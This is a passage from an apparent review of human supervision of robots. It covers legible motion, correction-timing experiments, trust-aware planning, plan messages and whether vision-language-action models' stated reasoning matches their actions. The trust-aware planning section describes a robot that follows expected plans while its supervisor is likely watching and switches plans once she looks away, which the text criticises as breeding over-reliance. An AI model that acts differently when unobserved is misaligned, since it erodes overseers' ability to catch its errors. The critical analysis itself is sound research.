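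Naming the target the robot has inferred is close to what a supervisor has to decide, but Liu and colleagues did not test cases where the robot was confidently wrong, and a supervisor most needs to notice the robot's mistakes. When the robot was right, a user could name the target correctly just by assuming that it had understood her. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) comes a little closer to testing this, because in some of its scenarios the goal changed partway through. Its system shows its intent through a guidance field, which helps the operator choose her commands. The system reduced disagreement between operator and robot most in those scenarios, and 10 of 12 participants preferred it to the alternatives.

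### Revealing the goal only when the partner needs it

The usual legibility score is higher the earlier a robot reveals its goal, whether or not anyone can use the information. If a robot is bringing a worker two boxes with identical contents, she gains nothing from knowing which one it will pick up first. A planner can instead estimate how the partner would act with and without the information, and reveal the goal only if the improvement is worth the extra movement.

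Researchers compared this approach with legible motion by having a robot guide 16 people along a public corridor. Two classroom doors lay ahead on the right, and the robot was going to the second. Whichever door the robot is going to, a follower should walk straight on until she is close to the first one, so knowing the destination earlier doesn't help her. The legible robot began to curve away from the first door after 4 seconds and moved towards the middle of the corridor. The need-based robot went straight until it was near the first door and then, at 6 seconds, moved briefly aside. This small movement is enough because a robot heading for the first door would already be turning towards it.

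People rated the need-based robot as more natural than the legible robot (3.8 out of 5 compared with 2.9). They also found it more predictable, more socially appropriate and, surprisingly, clearer about its intent. When the legible robot changed direction, people kept turning to look at it, and many followed it into the middle of the corridor. They rated the two robots about equally for safety and trust.

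This result challenges the idea that earlier is better, but the comparison was not entirely fair to legible motion. The researchers hadn't told people how many possible destinations there were, and an early swerve means little to someone who doesn't know there are two doors. Tracking errors also made the legible robot's curve wider than planned. The researchers excluded three people's data because of jerky motion, and they relied on ratings without measuring when anyone worked out the destination. Some participants still preferred the legible robot because its intention was so clear.

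There are reasons beyond this experiment for a robot not to exaggerate every reach. In the tea study, people already knew the goal on two orders out of four, and on a third the predictable reach was clear enough. Suppose legible motion adds 1.2 seconds to each reach, as it did on the arm that Liu and colleagues used, and saves a partner 3 seconds whenever she has to wait for the robot's choice. If she has to wait on two reaches in ten, exaggerating all ten adds 12 seconds to the robot's work and saves her 6. Exaggerating only those two adds 2.4 seconds and saves her just as much. Unneeded information can also do harm when it is spoken. In *The Effect of Robot Skill Level and Communication*, Lee, Paleja and colleagues (2023) paired people with a robot at doubles table tennis, and the teams played worse if the robot announced its intentions aloud.

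However, a supervisor may need the information sooner than a partner does. The guide robot's planner looked only 4 seconds ahead, because people tend to react about 3 seconds before a junction or a possible collision. That suits someone who only has to follow the robot. But if the technician needs 10 seconds to recognise a mistake and stop the robot before it reaches the wet floor, a planner designed only for the person walking beside the robot will reveal the turn too late for her.

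## Experiments in which people supervise a robot and can intervene

The technician may see early that the robot is about to turn left and still not know whether turning left is a mistake. A supervisor has to compare what the robot is going to do with what it should do, and decide whether the difference justifies intervening. The robot ends up on the wet floor if she misses a mistake, but the blood sample arrives late if she stops a robot that was doing its job. Experiments in which people can stop or correct a robot measure both kinds of error and how long people wait before they act.

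### Correcting a robot arm by hand

In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people each supervise a robot arm as it placed 64 coloured shapes on a board. Each shape belonged in the hole of the same colour, so people knew where it should go but had to work out whether the robot was heading there. They could take hold of the gripper at any time and guide it somewhere else.

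Half of the participants supervised a competent robot, which planned to place 48 of the 64 shapes correctly, and the rest supervised an incompetent one, which planned to place 16 correctly. Half of the planned errors would put the shape in a hole of the wrong colour, and the other half would leave it just outside the right hole. The arm moved legibly, predictably or illegibly. Illegible motion first headed towards holes that the robot was not going to use. Ten people supervised each of the six combinations of competence and motion.

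The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from their corrections and that successful placements would earn them a bonus. In fact the robot followed fixed paths, and everyone received the full bonus.

Wang and colleagues expected legible motion to bring earlier and more accurate corrections. They also expected people to trust the competent robot more, and therefore to correct it later. Instead, people corrected the competent robot earlier when it moved legibly or predictably:

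| Robot | Motion | Average time before correction | Share of path still to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | Legible | 13.6 s | 16% |
| Competent | Predictable | 13.5 s | 14% |
| Incompetent | Legible | 14.8 s | 4% |
| Incompetent | Predictable | 14.3 s | 5% |

These interventions came late. If the arm had moved at a steady speed, people would have had about 2.6 seconds to spare with the competent, legible robot and less than a second with the incompetent one. That was enough time to grab a gripper within arm's reach, but it would not be enough for a technician who needs ten seconds to intervene.

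Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a good robot to a high standard and step in at the first sign of trouble, but give a poor robot the benefit of the doubt. Another, more practical explanation is that someone who expects to correct three placements out of four may prefer to let the arm carry the shape most of the way and then move it the last few centimetres. As the researchers acknowledge, the evidence for the difference is weaker than the very small p-values suggest, because they treated 1,950 corrections from only 60 people as independent.

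### Why legible motion made no clear difference

Wang and colleagues found no evidence that legible motion improved the timing or accuracy of corrections. With the competent robot, people stepped in at almost the same moment whether the arm moved legibly or predictably. With the incompetent robot, they stepped in half a second later when the arm moved legibly. The researchers note that they could have missed a real benefit, since they tested ten people in each combination of robot and motion.

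Legible motion also had little chance to help in this task. Its advantage comes early in a movement, and these supervisors waited on average until the arm had covered at least 84% of its path. They had little reason to hurry, since the bonus depended on where the shapes ended up and a last-moment correction worked as well as an early one. A supervisor whose robot is approaching a wet floor can't wait that long, so she might benefit more from legible motion.

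Legible motion is also unsuited to half of the errors in this experiment. It can help an observer tell the red hole from the blue one, but not the red hole from a spot just beside it, because that spot isn't a candidate goal. In many real failures, the robot is probably also attempting the right job but doing it slightly wrong.

Legibility also has no obvious role in a later analysis. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, used data from 120 people doing the same task to train a program that predicts when a person will step in. Many people waited until the end of the movement, and early corrections made up only 6.5% of the data, so the researchers did not analyse them separately. They tested the features of the motion by removing them one at a time and checking whether the predictions got worse. Among the features that mattered, they name the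 efficiency of the path and how directly the arm was heading for the correct hole, but not legibility. Legibility may still matter to people, since the remaining features could have given the program much of the same information.

The 2025 study found only one clear difference between legible and predictable motion, which was in how physical effort related to precision. People who used more force tended to place the shape slightly more precisely when the incompetent robot moved predictably, but extra force went with almost no gain in precision when it moved legibly. The p-value was 0.0075, but this was the only significant result among the eleven comparisons the researchers list, so it could be due to chance.

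### Which robot's mistakes did people miss?

According to the published percentages, people failed to correct 11.3% of the incompetent robot's planned errors and 2.8% of the competent robot's. They needlessly corrected 9.8% of the competent robot's good placements and 2.0% of the incompetent robot's. Wang and colleagues had expected the opposite in both cases.

The percentages for missed errors don't fit the numbers of corrections in the same paper. The 30 people with the incompetent robot saw it plan 1,440 errors and 480 good placements. At the published rates, they would have made about 1,287 corrections, but the appendix lists 1,411. Swapping the two percentages, so that people missed 2.8% of the incompetent robot's errors, gives 1,409. For the competent robot, the appendix lists 539 corrections, compared with 608 at the published rates and 567 at the swapped rates.

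The simplest explanation is that the researchers swapped the two robots' percentages. If so, people missed more of the competent robot's errors, as Wang and colleagues originally expected, but only the raw data could settle this. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald's summary of the earlier findings includes that people corrected the competent robot sooner and sometimes needlessly, but leaves out the missed errors.

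The answer matters to anyone who designs supervisory work. If the published percentages are right, supervisors become lax with a robot that often fails, but if someone switched them, supervisors become lax with a robot that usually succeeds. That second problem is more familiar and harder to notice. The result for needless corrections is more certain, because switching those two percentages as well would make the totals fit less closely.

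Wang and colleagues propose that designers consider having a robot occasionally make deliberate, low-stakes mistakes so that people interrupt it less. Their experiment only weakly supports this, because the incompetent robot failed three times out of four rather than occasionally, and the published percentages show that people also missed more of its real errors. A hospital would probably not accept a robot that sometimes went to the wrong door on purpose.

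People also missed more errors in the first half of the session than in the second (p = 0.0095). They may have needed practice to recognise a failing placement, even though they knew the correct hole every time.

### Helping a robot explore tunnels

The arm took about 15 seconds over each placement and never recovered from a planned error by itself. A robot that explores on its own may take much longer to get into trouble and may get out of it without help, so its supervisor has to judge how long to wait before intervening. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, studied this judgement in 27 people. Eleven were novices, eleven knew something about robotics but had not used the study's simulator, and five were experienced.

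Participants watched a simulated tracked robot explore four sets of tunnels, where the aim was to cover as much ground as possible before time ran out. The robot's software, the operator's screen and the maps came from a team at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, which had used them in an underground robotics competition. The researchers recorded the robot's movements in advance, so everyone saw the same behaviour. In two recordings it got stuck, in a narrow tunnel or beside an obstacle. In another it stopped at a dead end, and in the last it went down a tunnel it had already covered instead of an unexplored one.

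A participant could intervene once in each recording by placing a waypoint, a position on the map for the robot to drive to. The recording then stopped. The researchers later ran the simulation forward from that moment to find out how much ground the robot would have covered.

The screen showed the robot's planned path on a three-dimensional map, along with its camera images and status. No comparison group had the path hidden, so the experiment doesn't test how well people can anticipate a robot from its behaviour alone. Participants who foresaw a problem might have noticed it in the robot's movement, the planned path or both.

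Novices intervened earlier than the two more experienced groups. When explaining why, they mentioned obvious signs, such as the robot stopping or coming close to a wall. The more experienced participants intervened closer to the point when the robot had been stuck for ten seconds, because they knew it sometimes freed itself. One participant with intermediate experience made it a rule to wait 10 to 20 seconds after the robot got stuck against a wall. An experienced user who had intervened for efficiency later thought the robot might have corrected itself if the user had been "more patient".

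The forward simulations suggest that novices' early interventions mostly did not reflect good anticipation, even though the robot was going to fail in every recording. After a novice intervened, the robot covered about as much ground as it would have with no help, and some novices made things worse. It covered more ground after interventions by the other two groups.

Where people sent the robot seems to have mattered as well as when, because a supervisor can correctly recognise that a robot needs help and still give it the wrong instruction. Most participants placed the waypoint close to the robot, but the experienced users pointed the robot away from the trouble. The others often pointed it in a direction that led to detours, and in one recording they directed it into the narrow tunnel where it was likely to get stuck.

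These comparisons need some caution. The experienced group had only five people. Jiang and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for some differences in ground covered, but the overall test across the groups gave only p = 0.036. The size of the benefit also varied widely between recordings.

The recording with the neglected tunnel is the most informative about anticipating a robot's plan. The robot drove without serious difficulty until late in the mission, then chose a longer tunnel it had already explored over a shorter new one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected the mistake, even though their screens showed the planned path. On average, the robot covered more ground when people left it alone. It had not stalled or hit a wall, so to notice the mistake people had to work out where it should go, by remembering where it had been and comparing the two tunnels.

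### Confidence and requests for help

Jiang and colleagues asked people to rate their confidence in their interventions out of 10, and 19 answered. Novices averaged 7.0, experienced users 6.8 and the intermediate group 4.2. Novices were as confident as experienced users, although the novices' interventions did little good. An employer would therefore learn very little by asking new supervisors whether they felt ready to work alone.

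All but two people were willing to help if the robot asked, and those two had no preference. Most preferred the robot to ask explicitly rather than leave them to notice the problem. Novices felt this more strongly, while experienced users were more inclined to step in unasked, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

The robot in the experiment never asked for help, so these answers show what people wanted, not whether requests would have improved their decisions. Requests might well have stopped novices from stepping in too soon. Supervisors also wouldn't have needed to stare at the screen, provided the robot could tell when it was in difficulty. A robot can detect that its tracks are turning while it isn't moving, but this one detected no problem when it chose the wrong tunnel, so it would not have asked for help.

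### Deciding whether to watch at all

Participants in both experiments had nothing to do except supervise. A supervisor with other work first has to decide whether to watch the robot, and her decision probably depends on how it has behaved before. The planner in *Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) takes this into account. The robot behaves as its supervisor expects while she is likely to be watching, and switches to more efficient behaviour once she trusts it enough to look away.

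The model represents trust as a number from 0 to 1, divided into four levels. At each level the supervisor watches with a certain probability, w, which falls as trust rises. For each task the robot can follow the expected plan, which is perfectly explicable, or the efficient one, which may look wrong to her. (The model also allows for a compromise between the two, but the researchers didn't test it on people.)

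If the robot follows the expected plan, the supervisor's trust moves up one level. If it follows another plan, trust changes with these probabilities:

- up one level: 1 − w
- no change: w × p
- down one level: w × (1 − p)

Here p depends on the plan's explicability score and is higher for plans closer to what the supervisor expects. In the experiment, the researchers set p to 0 for the efficient plan, so the supervisor would always lose trust if she saw it. The first line covers the case in which she doesn't watch and later finds that the robot has done the job. Her trust then rises regardless of how the robot did it, unless her trust is already at the highest level.

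The robot also has to consider what happens if the supervisor stops it. The expected cost of a plan is

(1 − w) × cost of the whole plan + w × cost if she is watching.

For an unexpected plan, the second cost includes the cost of everything the robot does before the supervisor stops it, plus a penalty for leaving the task unfinished. The planner searches for the policy with the lowest total cost over many tasks, weighting later costs slightly less than immediate ones.

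The researchers gave the robot a different task at each trust level. They later estimated the chance of watching from the choices of participants whose robot did not use the new planner:

| Trust | Chance of watching | Cost of expected plan | Cost of efficient plan | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 72% | 8 | 6 | Expected |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 64% | 12 | 6 | Expected |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 52% | 17 | 8 | Efficient |
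| 0.75 to 1 | 23% | 500 | 19 | Efficient |

If the robot were optimising only for the present task, at the lowest level it should follow the efficient plan only if the loss from being seen was less than about 9 units. At the highest level, this threshold rises to about 2,080 units. Part of the increase comes from the supervisor's lower chance of watching, but most of it comes from the 500-unit plan.

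The policy in the last column was the most common result when the researchers varied the model's settings. In a simulated example with a Mars rover, the planner chose the expected plan at the three lower levels of trust and the efficient one only at the highest. When trust started at the lowest level, the expected total cost was 179, compared with 416 for a rover that always did what its supervisor expected.

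### What happened to trust and cost

Zahedi and colleagues tested the policy with 79 people, nearly all students in computing and engineering, who played ten rounds of a supervision game. At the start of each round, participants chose whether to watch the robot or label images. Those who chose labelling could not see what the robot did, whereas the distracted walkers in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* still had the robot in front of them.

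Participants earned 100 points if the robot completed its task and another 100 for labelling images, but lost 200 if the robot failed. A participant who was watching could stop the robot for 50 points if it seemed to be doing something wrong. The map on the screen differed from the robot's map, so in most tasks the robot's efficient route looked impossible. After every round, participants rated how predictable and dependable the robot was, how much faith they had in it and how much they trusted it. The average of these ratings set the trust level for the next round.

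The researchers then excluded everyone who had watched in three rounds or fewer, because those people had seen too little of the robot's behaviour. They don't print the number that remained, but their statistics imply 52:

| Robot's policy | Recruited | Analysed | Trust in last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected first, efficient later | 24 | 18 | 0.74 |
| Always expected | 18 | 10 | Not printed |
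| Random choice of plan | 20 | 11 | 0.55 |
| Always efficient | 17 | 13 | 0.39 |

Trust ended higher with the new policy than with the random one (p = 0.03) or the always efficient one (p < 0.001). It rose faster still when the robot always did what people expected. The researchers found no significant difference in the increase between that policy and the new one (p = 0.15), but with 28 people they could easily have missed one. These results don't measure anticipation directly, because nobody had to say what the robot would do next and predictability was only one of the four ratings in the trust score.

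The total cost, which combined the cost of the robot's plans with the minutes that people spent watching, averaged 156 with the new policy and 3,170 with the always expected one. Zahedi and colleagues give a t value (the difference between two averages divided by the uncertainty in that difference) of 9.63. Calculating it from the printed averages, spreads and group sizes gives only about 2.4 to 3.7, depending on the formula and on whether the people who were later left out are included. The published conference version of *Trust-Aware Planning* and Zahedi's dissertation, *Computational Accounts of Trust in Human AI Interaction* (2023), have the same averages, spreads and t value of 9.63.

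The new policy still has a lower average cost with the corrected value, but the evidence is much weaker than the printed p-value of less than 0.00001 suggests. The size of the saving depends more on the choice of tasks than on trust. In the task used at the highest trust level, the expected plan cost 500 units, 26 times as much as the efficient one. A robot that always behaved as expected had to follow that plan in every round once a supervisor reached this level, and six such rounds would account for nearly all of its average cost. In the other three tasks the ratio was never much above two, so the new policy would have saved far less with those tasks alone.

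### Over-reliance after a run of expected behaviour

Under the new policy, the robot stops behaving as expected when the supervisor is least likely to be looking. This saves effort if the robot is right. But a supervisor who stops watching because the robot has always done what she expected will also miss the occasion when it is wrong. For example, after fifty ordinary trips to the laboratory, the technician has good evidence that the robot knows the way, but almost no evidence about whether its map includes tonight's wet floor.

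In the model, every job the robot finishes unwatched adds to the supervisor's trust, so her trust can rise without her learning anything about how the robot works. A robot that had been driving through a closed corridor for a week would gain as much trust as one that had been taking the proper route.

Zahedi and colleagues anticipate this worry and reply that their model assumes the robot understands the task correctly, so nothing terrible should happen if nobody is watching. Where the robot is unsure of its model, they propose adding a small chance that it will fail while unobserved, which would bring a large penalty and a rapid loss of trust. The planner might then avoid building complete trust, because a plan that keeps the supervisor watching some of the time would score better.

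The proposed change would work only as well as the robot estimates its own uncertainty. Suppose an error in its map would cause 10,000 units of damage unless the supervisor stepped in. If the robot puts the chance of an error at 1%, its expected loss per task is about 77 units at the highest trust level, where the supervisor watches 23% of the time, and 28 at the lowest. That difference gives it some reason to keep her attention. If it puts the chance at 0.01%, the expected losses are 0.77 and 0.28, and it has almost no reason to do so, even if the true chance is 1%. The change therefore doesn't help when the robot is confident and wrong, which is when the supervisor is most needed.

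Zahedi later defined appropriate trust in response to the same concern. A supervisor's trust is appropriate if her estimate of the robot's probability of success equals the actual probability. This is a sensible target, and it rules out trust that merely grows with every completed job. But the formula calculates the actual probability from the robot's own model of the task. If that model is wrong, the supervisor can meet the formula's standard and still trust the robot too much.

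We can't tell from the game how often trust turned into over-reliance. The 27 people the researchers excluded had watched least. Some of them may have preferred labelling images from the start, while others may have stopped watching because the robot had behaved well. A sensible player would also have learned from the scoring to ignore the robot. If the robot's map was right, as the model assumes, it would reach its goal whenever nobody stopped it, so a participant could earn 200 points by labelling images and at most 100 by watching.

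There is other evidence that people watch less as their trust grows. Zahedi analysed the choices of 62 people who played the game and estimated that the chance of watching fell from 67% at the lowest trust level to 28% at the highest. The correlation between trust and watching was fairly weak, at −0.21, so trust explained only about 4% of the variation in people's choices. The planner, however, assumes that the chance of watching depends only on trust. A robot that relied on this assumption might switch to its efficient plan in front of a supervisor who trusted it but still tended to watch.

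People may also watch a robot less because things have gone well. In another of Zahedi's experiments, 32 graduate students divided an hour between supervising a robot and paid marking of exam papers, and made this choice five times. The robot would take a cheaper, riskier route if they watched too little. The best strategy was to watch for about 20 minutes, just enough to keep the robot on the safe route. On the first attempt, only five students came close. Eighteen watched longer than necessary, and nine watched too little and lost money. Over the five attempts, 15 students who were earning well tried watching less, and lost heavily when the robot took the risky route.

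A robot may also earn a supervisor's trust on different tasks from the ones that matter. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2019) describes a robot that removes three plastic bottles from a table before a wine glass, because people who don't yet trust it intervene unnecessarily if it starts with the glass. This order makes sense if the robot can handle glass. If it can't, its success with the bottles persuades people not to intervene just before it drops the glass, even though they have no evidence yet about how hard it grips.

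Telling supervisors how much watching is enough is a partial remedy. In a second version of the marking experiment, Zahedi had 26 people watch a robot's journey step by step and move on to labelling images whenever they liked. Half were advised to watch at least 10 of the 29 steps. By the last round, those people watched for close to the recommended time, while the others' watching time still differed clearly from it. The advice was reliable because the researchers had programmed the robot and knew exactly when it would take a risk. A hospital could set a similar minimum for its technician, but someone would have to work it out from the robot's actual failures and recalculate it whenever the robot's software or the building changed.

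## Studies that compare behaviour with explicit messages

If the technician watches only the first part of a robot's journey, she can learn about the rest only from messages. People who work together but can't see each other have the same problem, and what they tell one another gives some idea of what a robot should report.

### What people tell teammates they cannot see

In one experiment, 13 teams of four people searched nine simulated rooms for coloured blocks and carried them to a collection point. Players could see only the room they were in and were not allowed to talk, so they coordinated by sending short on-screen messages. The researchers distinguished messages about the team's next goals, such as where to find the next block it needed, from reactive status updates, such as which room the sender was in.

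They then compared the five fastest teams with the five slowest. In the hardest task, collecting six blocks in a fixed order of colours, the fast teams sent goal messages at a higher rate (p = 0.039). In the easiest, where every block was blue, the slow teams sent more status updates (p < 0.01). The first result missed the threshold of 0.017 that the researchers had set to allow for making several comparisons. It's also unclear whether the goal messages made the teams faster, because announcing the delivery of a needed block counted as a goal message, and faster teams have more deliveries to announce per minute.

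The researchers used "implicit" to mean information that players offered without being asked. Goal messages and status updates were both explicit, and no player could watch a teammate work, so the results bear on what a robot should report, not on whether it can work in silence. They give some support to a robot telling the technician that it will go to the laboratory next rather than that it is now in corridor B.

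### Choosing which parts of a plan to tell

In *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, first presented in 2022, Persiani and Hellström (2025) have the robot describe its plan starting with the steps that reveal the most. If the robot listed every step in order, a supervisor might have to read several lines before learning anything useful.

The robot needs a model of what the listener already thinks, in the form of a list of possible plans with a probability for each. It goes through the combinations of steps in its real plan and calculates how much more probable the real plan would become if the listener heard about those steps. The gain from a statement is

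gain = log P(statement | real plan) − log P(statement),

where P(statement) is the average chance of hearing it across all the plans the listener considers possible.

Suppose the technician thinks four plans are equally likely, and the robot is equally likely to mention any step of the plan it is following. Mentioning the corridor gains nothing if all four plans include it. Mentioning a step that occurs only in the real plan and one other raises the real plan's probability from 0.25 to 0.5, a gain of 0.69. Mentioning a step that occurs only in the real plan raises it to 1, a gain of 1.39. A step that isn't in the real plan has a gain of minus infinity, so the robot never mentions one.

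In a study by Persiani and Hellström, ten people imagined meeting a robot in a warehouse corridor and asking what it was doing. The robot had to collect two objects and leave by one of three doors. Participants saw a still picture of the warehouse and a written list of the robot's planned actions, which grew one line at a time. After each line, they chose one of three possible goals or answered that they didn't know. The lines came in plan order, in reverse order or with the most informative first.

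When people received the most informative lines first, their hit rate reached 0.85 after 20% of the plan, or about two lines. They needed half the plan to do as well when the lines came in reverse order, from last to first, and almost all of it when the lines came in plan order. Reverse order works fairly well because the actions that achieve a goal tend to come at the end of the plan.

The informative order usually began with the objects and the exit door, which made up the goal, so participants had little left to infer. The result is good evidence that a robot should state its goal first, but it doesn't show that people understood the rest of the plan. In the published example, the first two lines mention a red circle and then a blue cube, although the robot will fetch the blue cube first. Someone who read the lines as a schedule would expect the robot in the wrong room. If the technician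 is worried about a wet floor, she needs to know the route, which this method tends to give late.

The experiment also can't show whether messages work better than watching, because nobody saw the robot move.

### Sending an update when the supervisor's picture is out of date

A robot also has to decide when to send a message. Swaminathan, Ren and colleagues, in *Use of Simulated Mental Models and Real-time Planning for Human-Robot Interaction*, describe a system for an operator who can't watch a group of robots continuously. It estimates what the operator believes and sends an update only when that belief has drifted too far from the facts. In the version they demonstrate, the belief that triggers updates is how long the mission will take:

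1. Before the mission, the program estimates its length from earlier simulations and assumes that the operator expects the same.
2. At every time step, it adds the time already spent to the time the robot still needs.
3. It compares this total with the figure it thinks the operator has in mind.
4. If the difference is above a preset threshold, it sends a message explaining the change and assumes that the operator now believes the new figure. Otherwise it sends nothing.
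5. If an obstacle has made the route impossible or inefficient, it plans a new one, and the cycle starts again.

For example, suppose the technician expects a delivery to take 6 minutes and the threshold is 1 minute. She receives no message about a 40-second delay. If the estimate reaches 7 minutes 10 seconds, she receives one, and she receives another only if the estimate then rises above 8 minutes 10 seconds or falls below 6 minutes 10 seconds.

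Swaminathan and colleagues so far have results from two simulated missions, with no human participants. For each mission, they plot the two time estimates and the moments when the program sent an update. They expect the system to improve operators' awareness and reduce their mental workload, and they plan to test this by comparing it with a system that reports every slight deviation.

A single number may not reflect the most important change. If the robot switches to an equally long route across the wet floor, its arrival time stays the same and the technician gets no message. Swaminathan and colleagues intend to add more features to the model. They also let the operator choose how to measure the difference between the two estimates, but one option, the correlation between them, won't work as described. Correlation is high when the estimates agree, and the program sends a message when the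 measure is above the threshold, so it would interrupt operators whose understanding was accurate.

The program also assumes that every message gets through. *A Unified Decision-Theoretic Model for Information Gathering and Communication Planning* (2020) describes an agent that plans its messages using a similar estimate of a person's beliefs. In experiments, the agent was robust to lost messages.

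There is some evidence from people that well-timed messages are better than none. It comes from the juice-pouring kitchen robot that weighs each message against a penalty. According to VentureBeat's *MIT CSAIL's CommPlan AI helps robots efficiently collaborate with humans*, the robot worked more safely and efficiently than a silent version and than versions that followed handwritten rules about when to speak. But a silent robot's movements aren't necessarily designed to be informative, so the comparison doesn't show how a legible robot would have done.

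### Showing a robot that is out of sight

Someone reading at a desk can't see a robot behind her, however legibly it moves. In *Implicit Projection*, Boateng, Zhang and Zhang tried to give such a person the information she would get from watching the robot, without interrupting her with a message. Participants wore a headset that added images to their view of the room, including a virtual shadow of the robot. The shadow moved left or right with the robot, and more of it appeared as the robot came closer. The headset covered only 34 degrees of the wearer's view, so the program compressed the half-circle behind the wearer into that space.

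The shadow is better described as an unobtrusive explicit update than as implicit communication, because it is a display that the designers added and not part of the robot's task. Boateng and colleagues call it implicit because people don't normally think of shadows as messages. They compared it with two other displays in the same headset, a map of the room and an arrow that always pointed to the robot. Participants read a document and had to respond when the robot arrived to make a delivery or pick something up. Later they guessed where it was heading, and the researchers measured how far off each guess was on a numbered floor plan.

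| Display | Robot's wait when delivering | Robot's wait when picking up | Average error in predicted destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | 10.3 s | 5.5 s | 0.24 |
| Map | 13.5 s | 8.8 s | 0.32 |
| Arrow | 15.7 s | 13.0 s | 0.57 |

People responded soonest with the shadow, but the statistics need care. The printed t values of 2.12, 2.13 and 1.75 appear to be the standard thresholds for samples of this size rather than test results. Boateng and colleagues also report p-values below 0.001 for the predicted destinations, but 17 people with the printed averages and spreads could not have produced values that low. The pickup times are more convincing because the differences are large compared with the variation between people.

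The researchers excluded seven of the 24 students, leaving 17, because something had blocked the camera or because the students had turned round to look at the robot. Those who turned round may have found the displays least adequate. The experiment also had no condition without a display, so it compares ways of showing a hidden robot but doesn't measure how much any of them helped.

The results also do not establish that the shadow interrupted people less. Participants rated it about as manageable as the map, and Boateng and colleagues report no measure of how well participants read the document.

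### Adding the plan to what people can see

A supervisor who can watch a robot may still want to see its plan. Schroder, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *SHRIMP*, tested how much this adds. Their 35 participants typed instructions for a kitchen task, such as putting two cups and a bowl into a box, and a language model turned the instructions into a plan for two robot arms. Everyone could watch a simulation of the plan before running it on the real arms. Each person used three versions of the system:

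- The first hid the plan, so people could judge it only from the simulated movements.
- The second also listed the plan's main steps.
- The third let people open each step, play it separately and edit the details.

Showing the list of steps did not significantly change how transparent the system seemed or how much control people felt they had. The editable version scored higher than the version with no plan on both transparency (4.77 compared with 4.34, p = 0.026) and control (3.50 compared with 3.15, p = 0.007). Schroder and colleagues conclude that people need to interact with a plan as well as see it, but the evidence is not conclusive because the editable version did not score significantly higher than the list of steps.

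People found the editable version more demanding than the list, with workload scores of 37.9 and 29.9. The difference was significant only for clearing the table, the easiest task, where some people saw no need for the additional controls. People did no better at the tasks with one version than with another.

The list may have added so little because people had already seen the simulated arms carry out the plan. A hospital robot gives no such preview, so its supervisor might gain more from a list of steps. The experiment also measured how well people felt they understood the system, not whether they could predict what the arms would do. Nineteen participants did say that seeing the steps helped them understand the plan, and one used them to find where the system had interpreted an instruction differently.

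### Motion compared with text, speech and lights

The most direct comparison is the experiment with the four-legged robot, in which Cohen and colleagues tested several signals for the same set of actions. People predicted the next action correctly 88% of the time from text, 82% from speech, 58% from lights, 44% from body motion and 14% when the robot gave no signal. Adding a second signal to text, speech or lights did not make people more accurate.

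The task was easy with text because an enlarged display named the action, for example that the robot was turning left, and participants then picked "Turn Left" from a list. They hardly needed to do more than read. A technician at the far end of a corridor might not be able to see the words. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that online videos may make explicit signals look more effective than they are in person.

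The figure for body motion is also hard to interpret. The robot leaned, bowed, crouched or stretched out its arm to show what it would do next, but these gestures were added to its walk and weren't part of its task. The condition with no signal was the closest to implicit communication, and its 14% is slightly below the 17% expected from random guessing among the six answers. However, the researchers had not planned the robot's path to be legible. Testing whether legible motion can replace text would require comparing text with a path optimised to be legible from the same viewpoint.

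People were poor judges of when they needed more information. With no signal, they rated their confidence at about 4.7 out of 7, although they were nearly always wrong. With body motion, they were right three times as often, but their confidence fell to about 4.2. With text or speech, it rose above 5.5. A supervisor watching a robot that gives no signal might feel fairly sure of its next action and see no reason to ask for an update.

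Lights also did better than behaviour in an earlier comparison. *Seeing Thru Walls* (2021) reports that people passing a robot felt more comfortable and better understood where it meant to go when it signalled with indicator lights than with its gaze. Messages don't always help, though, as the table-tennis teams found when their robot announced its intentions aloud.

### Robots that put their next step into words

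Text did well in Cohen and colleagues' experiment partly because it was true except where the researchers deliberately made signals conflict. Text that a robot writes itself is less certain to be true. Many current robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Some of these models first write out their reasoning, including the next step, and a supervisor could read this as a running status report.

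In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a robot model to list its whole plan, what it had done, and what it needed to do next. On tasks like those in its training, the written plans were always correct, and most failures happened because the robot's movements didn't follow them. For instance, the plan might be to pick up the soup, but the arm would pick up the cream cheese. Such text is a good guide to what the robot is meant to do, but a supervisor who relied on it would miss these failures.

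Wu and colleagues reduce the mismatch by making the movements fit the words. Their program generates several movements for each written step, simulates the outcome of each, and uses a second model to pick the outcome that best matches the text. This raised success by 8% on familiar tasks. The robot worked in a simulated environment, and the program could test each movement in a copy of it. Real hospitals can't be copied in this way, so the predicted outcomes would be less reliable there.

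A written step can match the robot's movement without influencing it. *Fast ECoT* (2025) describes a test for this that cuts the reasoning short, makes the model act at once, and measures how far the action differs from the one it would have chosen after finishing. A large difference means the missing reasoning mattered. The difference was notably small when the model acted before writing anything, so the full reasoning had changed its action little. To anticipate the next movement, a supervisor only needs the written step to match it. But to predict what the robot would do in a different situation, she needs to know whether the stated reason is the real one.

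Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, tested on a large scale whether driving models' behaviour matches what they say. The models describe the scene, give a reason for the next manoeuvre, name the manoeuvre and then produce a path. A separate AI model judged whether these outputs were consistent with each other. Its judgements had been checked beforehand against those of four human judges, and they matched the majority in 87% to 95% of test cases. The results below come from about 20,000 recorded driving scenes in Germany.

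| Training | Path matches stated manoeuvre | Path matches stated reason | All five checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 60.1% | 43.2% | 27.7% |
| Examples, then rewards for an accurate path | 73.6% | 59.1% | 43.4% |
| Examples, then rewards for an accurate path and consistent text | 82.5% | 71.1% | 61.4% |

Rewarding consistency made the model's path match its stated manoeuvre much more often, and the paths were only about 4% less accurate than those of the model rewarded for accuracy alone. Even so, the best model's path contradicted its stated manoeuvre in more than one scene in six. Foutter and colleagues also point out that text that matches the path may still be a rationalisation of a decision the model reached in another way.

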